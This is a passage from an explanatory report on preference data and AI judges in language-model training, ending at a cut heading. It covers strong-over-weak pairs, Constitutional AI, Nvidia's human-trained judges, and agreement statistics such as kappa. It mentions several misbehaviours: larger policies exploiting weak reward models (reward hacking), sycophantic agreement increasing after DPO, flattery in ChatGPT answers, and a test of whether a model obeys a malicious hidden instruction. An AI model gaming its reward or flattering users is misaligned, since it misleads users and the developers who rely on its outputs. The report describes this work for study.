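The Allen Institute ran into the same problem when it used a judge. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it tried to modernize the UltraFeedback pipeline with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models in the pool. The new data did no better than the data for the previous version, Olmo 2. The team suspected that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed because nearly all the answers were now good. It therefore made sure that weak models always contributed answers, and it rejected the worst answer instead of a random one. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks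 for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before preference training) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Updated pipeline with GPT judge | 55.4 |
| Weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| Worst answer as the rejected one, too | 57.4 |
| Strong-over-weak pairs, no judge | 57.6 |
| Strong-over-weak pairs plus GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

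The pairs without a judge matched the best judged ones, and combining the two beat either alone. More than two thirds of the combination's advantage over unjudged pairs comes from a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that benchmark, the advantage is about one point.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, uses both kinds of pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides its roughly 260,000 pairs into 125,000 that match an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The two larger sets favored long answers, so the developers dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

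Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, uses 200,000 pairs from the same two Qwen models and no judge. One reason was that a judged pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few models with open reasoning existed. The other reason was that imitating Qwen3 32B's answers had stopped helping and made the model worse. Training the 7-billion-parameter version to prefer those answers over the 0.6B model's raised its average score from 70.1 to 72.7. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in mid-2025, also used strong-over-weak pairs, according to Melikidze and colleagues.

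Later tests have been less favorable. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares datasets whose pairs all come from one combination of models with the preference mix for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2. The Olmo 2 mix raised the average score of Qwen2 1.5B by 3.2 points, while pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it by 0.2. For Gemma 2 2B, the gains were 3.8 and 0.3 points. Both of the models trained were small and had already been through post-training, so the results may apply less to a larger model straight from the imitation stage.

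Melikidze and colleagues found that the Qwen3 pairs worked very well for DPO but poorly for training a reward model. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the Qwen3 pairs raised the score by 10 points, while randomly chosen pairs with AI labels raised it by 28. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety. A reward model trained only on comparisons between the same two models may have learned to tell them apart, which is of little use for scoring responses from other models. The pairs also did poorly with two alternatives to DPO, although Geng and colleagues had succeeded with one of them, SimPO, using other pairs.

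Dropping the judge may also have side effects on behavior. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with a user who was wrong. The rate of such agreement was higher after training only on strong-over-weak pairs than after training only on GPT-judged pairs.

### Choosing and cleaning the pairs

If the contrast within a pair matters so much, a developer could select high-contrast pairs before paying to label them. The ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline, from researchers at ETH Zurich, does this by choosing from the answers that 30 open-weight models give to each prompt. Several small neural networks each predict a score for every answer, and the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain the score is. DeltaUCB, one of the selection methods, picks the two answers whose scores could plausibly differ most.

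Suppose the predicted scores are 1.0 ± 0.5 for answer X, −1.0 ± 0.2 for answer Y, and −0.8 ± 0.9 for answer Z. X could then score as high as 1.5, Y as low as −1.2, and Z as low as −1.7. The largest possible gap is 2.7 between X and Y and 3.2 between X and Z, so the software sends X and Z to the AI judge. The judge scores both on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the resulting label helps train the networks before the next batch.

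With this method or a close relative called DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better models than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. On the full set of prompts, DRTS raised the average over four benchmarks by 12.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the original UltraFeedback data. The Qwen3 pairs, which were made without a judge, raised it by 13.7 points, but their lead came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 7.7 points for the Qwen3 pairs and 8.3 for DRTS.

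This method needs fewer labels but may not save money, because thirty models have to answer every prompt. When an AI label costs a few cents, generating the answers may cost more than judging them. The method makes more sense for labels from doctors or engineers, and Melikidze and colleagues have expert fields in mind.

A developer can also clean up existing data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five open preference datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 data and the human-labeled HelpSteer, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, and many of the pairs are close, so this doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. But HelpSteer's human labels agreed with the reward model no more often than GPT-4's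 labels did.

The team then kept pairs with well-written prompts on which the reward model agreed with the label, and added back examples of tasks the filter had thinned out. The result, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data. All eight models the team trained did better with UltraMix than with the Tülu 3 data. The score of SmolLM3's checkpoint from the imitation stage, for example, rose from 46.6 to 50.9 with the Tülu 3 data and to 52.0 with UltraMix. Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mixture after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

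### Whether cost explains the switch

The reasons that the teams give differ more than a simple story about cheap labels would suggest.

| Recipe | Preference pairs | Basis for the label | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | 340,025 | GPT-4 scores | Human labels take too much time and money; AI labels improve as models do |
| Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | 271,409 (8B); 334,302 (70B) | GPT-4o scores for most pairs | For this judge over others: ease of use, price and speed |
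| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B (Geng and colleagues) | about 271,000 | Model size | Cheaper and simpler; no stronger model needed |
| Olmo 3 Think (*Olmo 3*) | 200,000 | Model size | Too few open reasoning models for a judged pool |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (*Olmo 3*) | 259,922 | Model size and GPT judge, about half each | The two sources improve different skills |
| ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze and colleagues) | about 60,000 in the main test | AI judge's scores | Large, repeatable experiments at lower cost |

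For UltraFeedback, a rough estimate of the human price is possible. A prompt and its four answers average about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,050 words. At the Google Cloud rate from 2023 that Lee's team used, $0.11 per 50 words, the bill would have been

one prompt: 1,050 / 50 × $0.11 = $2.31

all prompts: 63,967 × $2.31 = $148,000

That pays for one person to read everything once. Having people score the four aspects separately could cost up to four times as much. If GPT-4 processed the answers once per aspect, this cost about $10,800 at list prices, plus the cost of the scoring instructions, rationales and critiques. A university group could perhaps find the money for GPT-4, but paying people would take a large grant.

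The Allen Institute had more money. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or nearly four cents per pair. At $1 per label, the low end of the prices in Lambert's textbook, human labels for the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost $334,000. That model's DPO run took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, which costs less than $4,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The institute could probably have bought human labels once, since it trains models of this size, but they would have cost far more than the DPO run.

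Buying human labels once would not have been enough, because developing these recipes meant labeling data repeatedly. Tülu 3 had five judges label the same data and remade three existing datasets to see what changed. Olmo 3 built a new judged dataset, found that it was no improvement, and changed how it selected the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge score every answer from all 30 models in advance, about 1.8 million answers for the UltraFeedback prompts alone. At 33 seconds per answer, the pace implied by Bansal's payments to crowdworkers, scoring those answers would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Cheap AI labels made it possible to run experiments that nobody would have paid people to do, and experiments like these led to the strong-over-weak shortcut.

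All these teams wanted to release their data, but that is a weaker explanation for their use of AI labels. Human labels can be released too, as those in HelpSteer2 and Anthropic's helpfulness data were.

The switch has left open recipes dependent on very few companies. OpenAI's models judged UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and half of Olmo 3 Instruct, so any consistent bias in those judges, such as a bias toward long answers, affects all three. Both versions of Olmo 3 also use prompts from UltraFeedback. Tülu 3's comparison of judges suggests that an open-weight model could have replaced OpenAI's by 2024 with little loss in benchmark scores. Strong-over-weak pairs need no judge, but they make the recipe depend on whoever trained the strong model. For Olmo 3, that model is Alibaba's Qwen3. Its weights are public, so other teams can keep generating such pairs even after OpenAI retires its judge models.

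## What commercial developers automated and where they still pay people

Large commercial developers can afford human labels that would strain a university's budget, so price has less influence on what they automate. Those that describe their methods use AI judges mainly to label harmful content and to score the huge number of answers a model generates during training. They still pay people to compare answers for helpfulness, supply difficult tasks and check finished models. They also use some of the human labels to train the AI judges.

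Anthropic and Nvidia have published counts and procedures, but some of the most concrete recent evidence on Google and OpenAI comes from contractors who talked to reporters.

### Anthropic's written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people judged which of two answers was more helpful, and a language model judged which was less harmful. The dataset had 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so the model supplied about 57% of the labels. Lambert calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF.

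The researchers wrote the "constitution", a list of 16 short principles. Under one of them, the model must choose the less harmful answer, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Many of the others express much the same idea in different words.

The method used these principles twice. First, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful content. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. The new answer advised against hacking because it invades the neighbor's privacy. They did this four times for each prompt, then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.

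That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge picked the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle. The probabilities the judge gave the two answers became soft labels, as in the later work by Lee's team. When the judge reasoned in writing first, these probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. They then trained a reward model on both the AI labels and the human helpfulness labels, and the rest was ordinary RLHF.

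People still did a good deal of the work on harmlessness. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model produced the other 140,335 from examples. The model that criticized and rewrote the answers had learned to be helpful from human labels. Crowdworkers also made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to evaluate the results.

Bai and colleagues say they developed the method to study how AI could help supervise other AI, to stop the assistant from giving evasive answers, to make the goals of training readable, and to change those goals without collecting new human labels. They also say that AI supervision may be more efficient than human feedback, but they give no prices.

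Anthropic already had human harmlessness labels from an earlier project, so saving money can't have been the main point of this experiment. The earlier instructions had simply asked workers about harm, and "I can't answer that" is a harmless reply, so models trained on the labels became evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. To fix this with human labels, Anthropic would have had to write new instructions and collect the comparisons again, whereas with an AI judge it could edit a sentence and rerun the labeling. When some of the new models became preachy, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the answers seemed to improve.

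In the paper's best-known result, crowdworkers found the models trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than the model trained on human ones. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and the people who made the older training labels had no such instruction. The human-labeled model was therefore judged by a standard its labelers hadn't been given. The result is good evidence that developers can update the instructions quickly, but weaker evidence that the AI judge would beat people who followed the same instructions.

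A list of 16 principles is far easier to understand than 182,831 labels, but it doesn't show how the judge applies a word like "ethical" to a particular pair. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc and think a wider group should redevelop them. They also warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made, and that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people haven't observed closely.

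The paper doesn't show that helpfulness labels have to come from people. The researchers expected that a model could also learn to be helpful without human labels, but they left the test for later. Their experiments used research models from 2022. Lambert says that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for Claude, but the division of labor between people and AI may have changed since 2022.

### Nvidia's human-trained judges

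Nvidia, the chip company, has continued to buy human preference labels for its Nemotron family of open models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, recruited the annotators for general, science and programming questions, and the translation company Translated recruited those for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators had to have worked as software engineers.

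Three to five people judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two of explanation. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Nvidia then kept the three judgments that agreed most. If four annotators gave 2, 2, 1 and −3, for example, Nvidia would drop the −3 and round the average of the rest, 1.67, to 2. If the closest three were more than two points apart, Nvidia discarded the pair.

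UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as its labeler, but Wang and colleagues give three reasons for not doing the same. The first is that a dataset can't be better than its labeler, and GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better answer. Reward models trained on good human data scored substantially higher. The other two reasons are that GPT-4 prefers answers like its own and that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of the labels. The RewardBench score is the weakest argument, because Wang and colleagues later reject that benchmark as flawed and too easy for the best models. The licensing argument is stronger, because Nvidia wanted to let other companies use the data. It even replaced ChatGPT's turns in the sample conversations with text from other models.

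These human labels teach an AI judge to score answers during training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a "generative reward model", a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. Nvidia trained it on HelpSteer3, human votes from a public chatbot leaderboard and synthetic safety data, rewarding it for matching the recorded ranking and helpfulness scores. Nvidia chose this design because, according to several studies, such judges handle unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry reward models do, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

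*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares every pair of answers the policy generates for a prompt. A separate adjustment favors shorter answers of good quality, so that training doesn't make the policy's answers needlessly long.

By June 2026, Nvidia was using a judge as large as the policy it was training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a 550-billion-parameter model, says that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in smaller or less capable reward models. Reasoning judges helped, but substantial failures remained. Nvidia therefore built a judge from Ultra's checkpoint after the imitation stage and trained it on more data. The report's description of the judge does not give the size of the larger dataset or the share that people labeled.

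This judge can also follow written principles, similar to those in Anthropic's constitution. After each round of training, the team looked for weaknesses in the policy's chat answers and collected data to address them. To change what the judge emphasized, the team could give it another principle instead of training a new reward model.

Nvidia calls Nemotron's preference training RLHF, though a language model makes every judgment that the policy trains on. The name is defensible, since a model also supplies the reward in ordinary RLHF. Tülu 3 differs mainly in its choice of judge. The Allen Institute used GPT-4o without further training, while Nvidia trained its judges on human comparisons that it had paid for and could inspect.

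Other parts of the Ultra pipeline need no preference labels from people. Hidden tests check whether a programming fix works, an open-weight OpenAI model checks mathematical solutions against reference answers, and a simple program checks whether the policy has obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a document. For these parts, Nvidia pays for material instead of labels. It worked with data vendors on research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and it used professional assignments from a company called AfterQuery. Other models then produced the worked examples that Nemotron learned from. Nvidia has probably moved some of its spending from judging answers to writing problems, although a vendor may use AI for that too.

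Nvidia also handled harmful content separately. For HelpSteer3, it removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotators compared answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a similar exclusion for the previous dataset. Nvidia used synthetic data to train the Nemotron 3 Nano judge on safety. This division of work is much like the one in Anthropic's Constitutional AI three years earlier, which used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

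### Kimi and DeepSeek

The Chinese company Moonshot combines rewards from automatic checks with a "self-critique rubric reward", for which the model evaluates its own outputs (*Kimi K2*, 2025). According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the report, software checks the answers in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and for creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics.

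According to another reader's notes, also titled *Kimi K2*, the judge first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, and human annotators contributed some of the rubrics. The in-house data could contain labels from people, models or both. According to Kimi's announcement, an AI judge also graded simulated tasks against rubrics, and only high-quality examples went into the training data.

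DeepSeek seems to have moved in the same direction with the models it presented in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kili Technology, a data vendor, writes that DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative one on tasks without checkable answers. According to Kili, this reduced the need for large-scale human annotation, but DeepSeek still needed data with rubrics for the new model to follow. Kili has no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline of human annotation, but it does have one to stress the annotation that is still needed. Fireworks AI, which also sells services to AI developers, writes that the model itself learns to judge through reinforcement learning, and warns that a model that judges itself may develop blind spots.

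Neither account gives the number of human labels DeepSeek still uses. The kinds of work people still do for Kimi are known, but their contribution is also hard to measure. A few hundred rubrics from annotators could shape millions of verdicts, so even a count of human labels wouldn't show how much influence people had.

### Raters at Google and OpenAI

Google's published research does not reveal how it trains its commercial models. Lee's team showed that a Google model could replace human labelers in experiments on summaries and dialogue, but Google may not have made the same change for Gemini, its main model family. Two press reports describe the work from the labelers' perspective.

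*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarizes a WIRED investigation. The raters assessed, rewrote and tested answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. Most of those who lost their jobs in August 2025 worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an automatic rater that could replace them.

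If the documents mean what they seem to mean, the human labels were highly valuable for a limited time. Each one improved Google's products and also helped make later labels unnecessary. The technique would be ordinary, since every reward model trained on human labels does the same. This case differs in that the raters said they worried the automatic version would replace them altogether.

The layoffs are poor evidence that it did. The only reason GlobalLogic gave one worker was that the project was winding down. Many workers said they were laid off for complaining about pay and conditions, and at least two filed retaliation charges with the US labor board. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment and working conditions. If GlobalLogic still had close to the 2,000 "super raters" it hired at the peak, laying off more than 200 people left it with a large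 workforce.

Google began building that team in 2023, when Lee and colleagues were already estimating that AI labels cost a small fraction of what human labels did. It recruited people with advanced degrees, along with teachers and writers, which suggests there was still demand for skilled judgment. GlobalLogic paid its direct hires $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Google was still buying human labels, but its suppliers were trying to spend less on them.

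OpenAI was also paying for human judgment on a large scale in 2026. Cox (2026) reports in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that the company's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. In one of them, Project Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the answers, looking for problems such as flattery and ChatGPT presenting itself as too human.

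Contractors told Cox that using AI was the quickest way to get fired. The internal rules ban AI tools, including the spelling tool Grammarly and automatic translation, even for the reviewers who check other people's work. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a worker which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, confirmed that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes people who use them.

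The ban makes commercial sense because a contractor who secretly asks a chatbot is charging OpenAI for an AI label that it could produce itself for far less. Worse, the label enters the dataset as a human one. If OpenAI wants human labels to find errors that its models share, the hidden AI labels will tend to repeat those errors. Nvidia's ban on language models for HelpSteer3 fits the same reasoning.

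The human labels aren't necessarily good. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one. Nvidia's filter would probably catch much of this, because such a rater's judgments would often be outliers, but nobody would notice if only one person rated each answer. The report is based on a few anonymous workers and some internal documents. It shows that OpenAI's suppliers enforce the rule and that people break it, but not how much of the data is affected.

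### Why companies that can afford people use AI judges

Companies have documented some of the reasons for the switch, while others are inferences from their behavior.

| Explanation | What the companies have written | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals quickly | Bai and colleagues name it as a motive; *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives it as an advantage of principles | How much time it saves |
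| Reward hacking | *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* give it as the reason for judges that reason | Whether other developers had the same reason |
| Answers too hard for people | Bai and colleagues name it as a long-term concern | That it decides who labels answers today |
| Harmful content | Bai and colleagues mention it as a benefit for people who write attacks | That it explains Nvidia's synthetic safety data |
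| Price | Bai and colleagues say only that AI supervision may be more efficient | That it was decisive for large companies |
| Competition | No stated motive in the papers on Constitutional AI or HelpSteer3 | That release schedules force developers to automate |

Price is a weak explanation for the stored labels. At $10 per prompt, toward the top of Lambert's range, the HelpSteer3 set would cost about $405,000. That is the size of a large research grant, but it would hardly be decisive for Nvidia, which trains a 550-billion-parameter model and did buy the labels.

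Live scoring is different, because the delay would stop training even if the money didn't matter. Nemotron 3 Nano used 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt in one stage of its reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge compared every pair of answers, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2:

pairs per prompt: 16 × 15 / 2 = 120

pairs per step: 128 × 120 = 15,360

At 33 seconds per judgment, the pace estimated for Bansal's crowdworkers, people would need 141 hours of work to do the scoring for a single training step. That explains why a model does the scoring, but a conventional reward model would avoid the delay too. Reward hacking better explains why Nvidia now uses a model that reasons.

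The best-documented explanation for the switch to AI feedback is that it saves time between model versions. Anthropic's team wanted to change the assistant's behavior without another round of labeling, and four years later Nvidia valued its judge's principles for much the same reason. The time saved is limited, though. At 33 seconds each, forty people could relabel all 182,831 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in about a week, not counting the time to recruit and train them.

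Competition probably makes that week of delay matter more, because a company racing to release its next model has reason to avoid anything that holds up its researchers. But this is an inference, and competition can also lead a company to buy more human labels if it thinks they will make its model better than a rival's.

There is little documentation that developers wanted to spare people from harmful content. Bai and colleagues write that their method may remove the need for an "army" of people who do the "unsavory work" of provoking harmful answers. However, they mention this near the end of the paper, not among their four stated motives, and their own project relied on tens of thousands of prompts from such people. Nvidia doesn't cite annotators' welfare as its reason for removing unsafe material, and may have had other reasons, such as wanting a dataset it could publish.

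When answers are hard to judge, companies have so far hired more qualified annotators or, where they can, used tasks with checkable answers. Nvidia responded to harder prompts by hiring annotators with degrees, and Google's contractor did the same with its super raters. Bai and colleagues argue that people will need AI help to supervise systems that match or exceed human ability, but Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model playing a specialist can replace a real one in preference labeling. HealthBench combines physicians' criteria with an AI judge.

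Lambert observes that, despite all these reasons to automate, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Lambert works on open models, outside those labs, and cites no internal documents, so this is an informed impression. Wang and colleagues offer some support, noting in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although these companies had access to the strongest models.

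Hiring specialists shows only that the companies expect to benefit from them, and some may write problems rather than compare answers. Still, the idea of a moat makes economic sense, because competitors can all buy verdicts from the same commercial models at the same price, but not the comparisons that a rival has collected privately from engineers, doctors or its own users. Lambert also hypothesizes that human data may give a developer finer control over how a product behaves, though nobody has tested this. Project Lily would fit the hypothesis, since a model trained to please may also fail to detect flattery in its own answers.

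Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. A company that can get as many cheap AI labels as it wants has more reason to pay people for the judgments its models can't supply.

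## How often AI labels match human labels

The standard way to test an AI judge is to have it and people label the same comparisons, then count how often their labels match. In 2023, GPT-4 matched people about as often as people matched each other. But people disagreed with each other a good deal, which limits what such a result can show. The performance of current judges ranges from very good to no better than chance, depending on the task.

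### Allowing for chance

Two labelers who guess at random still agree on half of all pairs, or on a third if they can also call a tie. Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the labelers match no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always match.

Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs, each with one answer from a new model and one from an old model. The person prefers the new model on 90 pairs. The judge also prefers it on 90, though not always the same ones. They both pick the new model on 83 pairs and both pick the old one on 3, so they agree 86% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But two labelers who picked the new model at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so

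kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

The judge and the person agree mostly because the new model is usually better. The person preferred the old model in ten pairs, and the judge agreed in only three of them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes this effect in comparisons where one model wins most of the time.

Kappa also depends on how researchers record the choices. If they shuffle the answers and record "first" or "second" instead of the model's name, chance agreement falls to about 50%, and the same 100 judgments give a kappa of 0.72. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. For groups of more than two labelers, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

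### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). The study collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of comparisons, and two people agreed with each other on 81%.

Those percentages leave out ties, and the researchers counted a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. With ties included, the rates were 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for people. Dropping the ties removed about a third of the comparisons, presumably many of the closest ones. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were, rising from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer who compares two answers from the same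 policy can expect agreement closer to 70%.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three sets of test prompts. Each student judged every pair and could call a tie. GPT-4 matched a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students matched each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time.

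Matching a majority vote is easier than matching a single person's label because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose three people and an AI judge each pick the better answer 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them match on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of the three people is right 90% of the time, so the judge matches it on 74% of pairs. The judge then looks better than the people, 74% to 68%, though all four are equally accurate. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports such a result and warns against this comparison. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem by also comparing each student with the majority of the other three labelers, including GPT-4. The students scored 60% to 63%, still below GPT-4.

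### Current judges on everyday chat

Some current AI judges agree with people on chat answers a little more than people agree with each other. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) took three human labels per item, replaced one with a model's label, and checked whether agreement rose or fell. On the chat comparisons in MultiPref, the three people's agreement score, alpha, was only 0.28. If both choices were equally common, two people would match 64% of the time. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Two of the three pairings in a mixed group involve the model, so Gemini's own agreement with people must have been roughly 0.36 and GPT-5.6 Terra's roughly 0.22.

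AI judges do worse on some newer questions of taste. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers containing advertising, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight AI judges matched the human labels only about half the time. A small Qwen3 judge that the researchers trained on human preferences did better than that vote. The eight judges tended to vote alike, so extra judges added little independent evidence.

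### Checkable correctness

When questions have a right answer, researchers can compare a judge with the truth instead of people's preferences. JudgeBench does this with pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that the answers come from verifiable sources so that judges have less opportunity to rely on style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the leading reward models once scored only about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

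The best judges have improved a lot since then. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 1,500 from RewardBench, an older benchmark that mixes chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B (a reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
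| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

These judges score almost the same on RewardBench, but their JudgeBench scores span 29 points. The models that reason before answering score much higher on JudgeBench, probably because a judge often has to solve the problem to see which answer is wrong. A developer who chose a judge by its RewardBench score could pick Skywork over GPT-6 and get much worse labels for mathematics.

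RewardBench 2 is harder than the original because the judge has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores only 25%. In a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-6 picked correctly on only 75%, even though it nearly always spots a wrong solution on JudgeBench. Skywork picked correctly on 79%, but the sample is too small to rank the two.

Strong AI judges closely match people when grading answers to factual questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers to questions about obscure facts and agreed with three graduate students on 90% to 93% of them, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88. Judges do much worse at spotting invented content in longer text when they have no source to check it against. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on 56% of 200 such answers, half of which people had labeled as containing inventions. Its average stated confidence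 was 96%. It matched 69% of the labels on summaries that it could compare with the original document.

### Specialist fields and other languages

Results in specialist work vary more, and most come from small studies that used one or two AI judges on a narrow task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether answers broke a particular rule in a rubric, and the judge agreed with the people almost as often as they agreed with each other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) covers expert judgments about software design. For *NormasTCU* (2026), people and models rated how relevant Brazilian Portuguese documents were to a search.

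| Source | Judge | Kappa with people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | Gemini | 0.75 (with the consensus) | not given |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* | GPT-5.5 | 0.59 (with the majority) | 0.72 |
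| *NormasTCU* | Three models, two prompts each | 0.32–0.53 | 0.55–0.73 |

The AI judge of software design fell short even though it only had to match the majority vote, which was the easier target. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had a kappa of 0.40, which rose to 0.48 when the researchers added one sentence telling it to be more conservative. Some of the disagreement in such studies therefore comes from the instructions, and a developer can fix it with little effort after looking at a few dozen human labels.

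In the psychosis study, agreement with the human consensus varied widely by question, so an overall figure can be misleading. Agreement was almost perfect (0.97) on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished what the user had said. A jury of three models had an overall kappa of 0.74, slightly below Gemini's alone.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested AI judges on ContextualJudgeBench, where the better answer is the one that sticks to the supplied documents. Most open-weight models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They often rated an attempted answer above a refusal, even when the documents didn't contain the information. This is a serious error in legal work, but further training on suitable preference pairs reduced it.

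The Brazilian figures suggest that AI labels may match human labels less well in languages other than English, but they come from relevance ratings rather than preference labels, and something other than language could explain the weaker agreement. The models agreed with each other (0.63 to 0.91) much more than with the people. They seem to have applied a common standard of relevance that the people didn't share, so using a second model to check the first would have confirmed the first one's errors.

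### Standing in for an annotator

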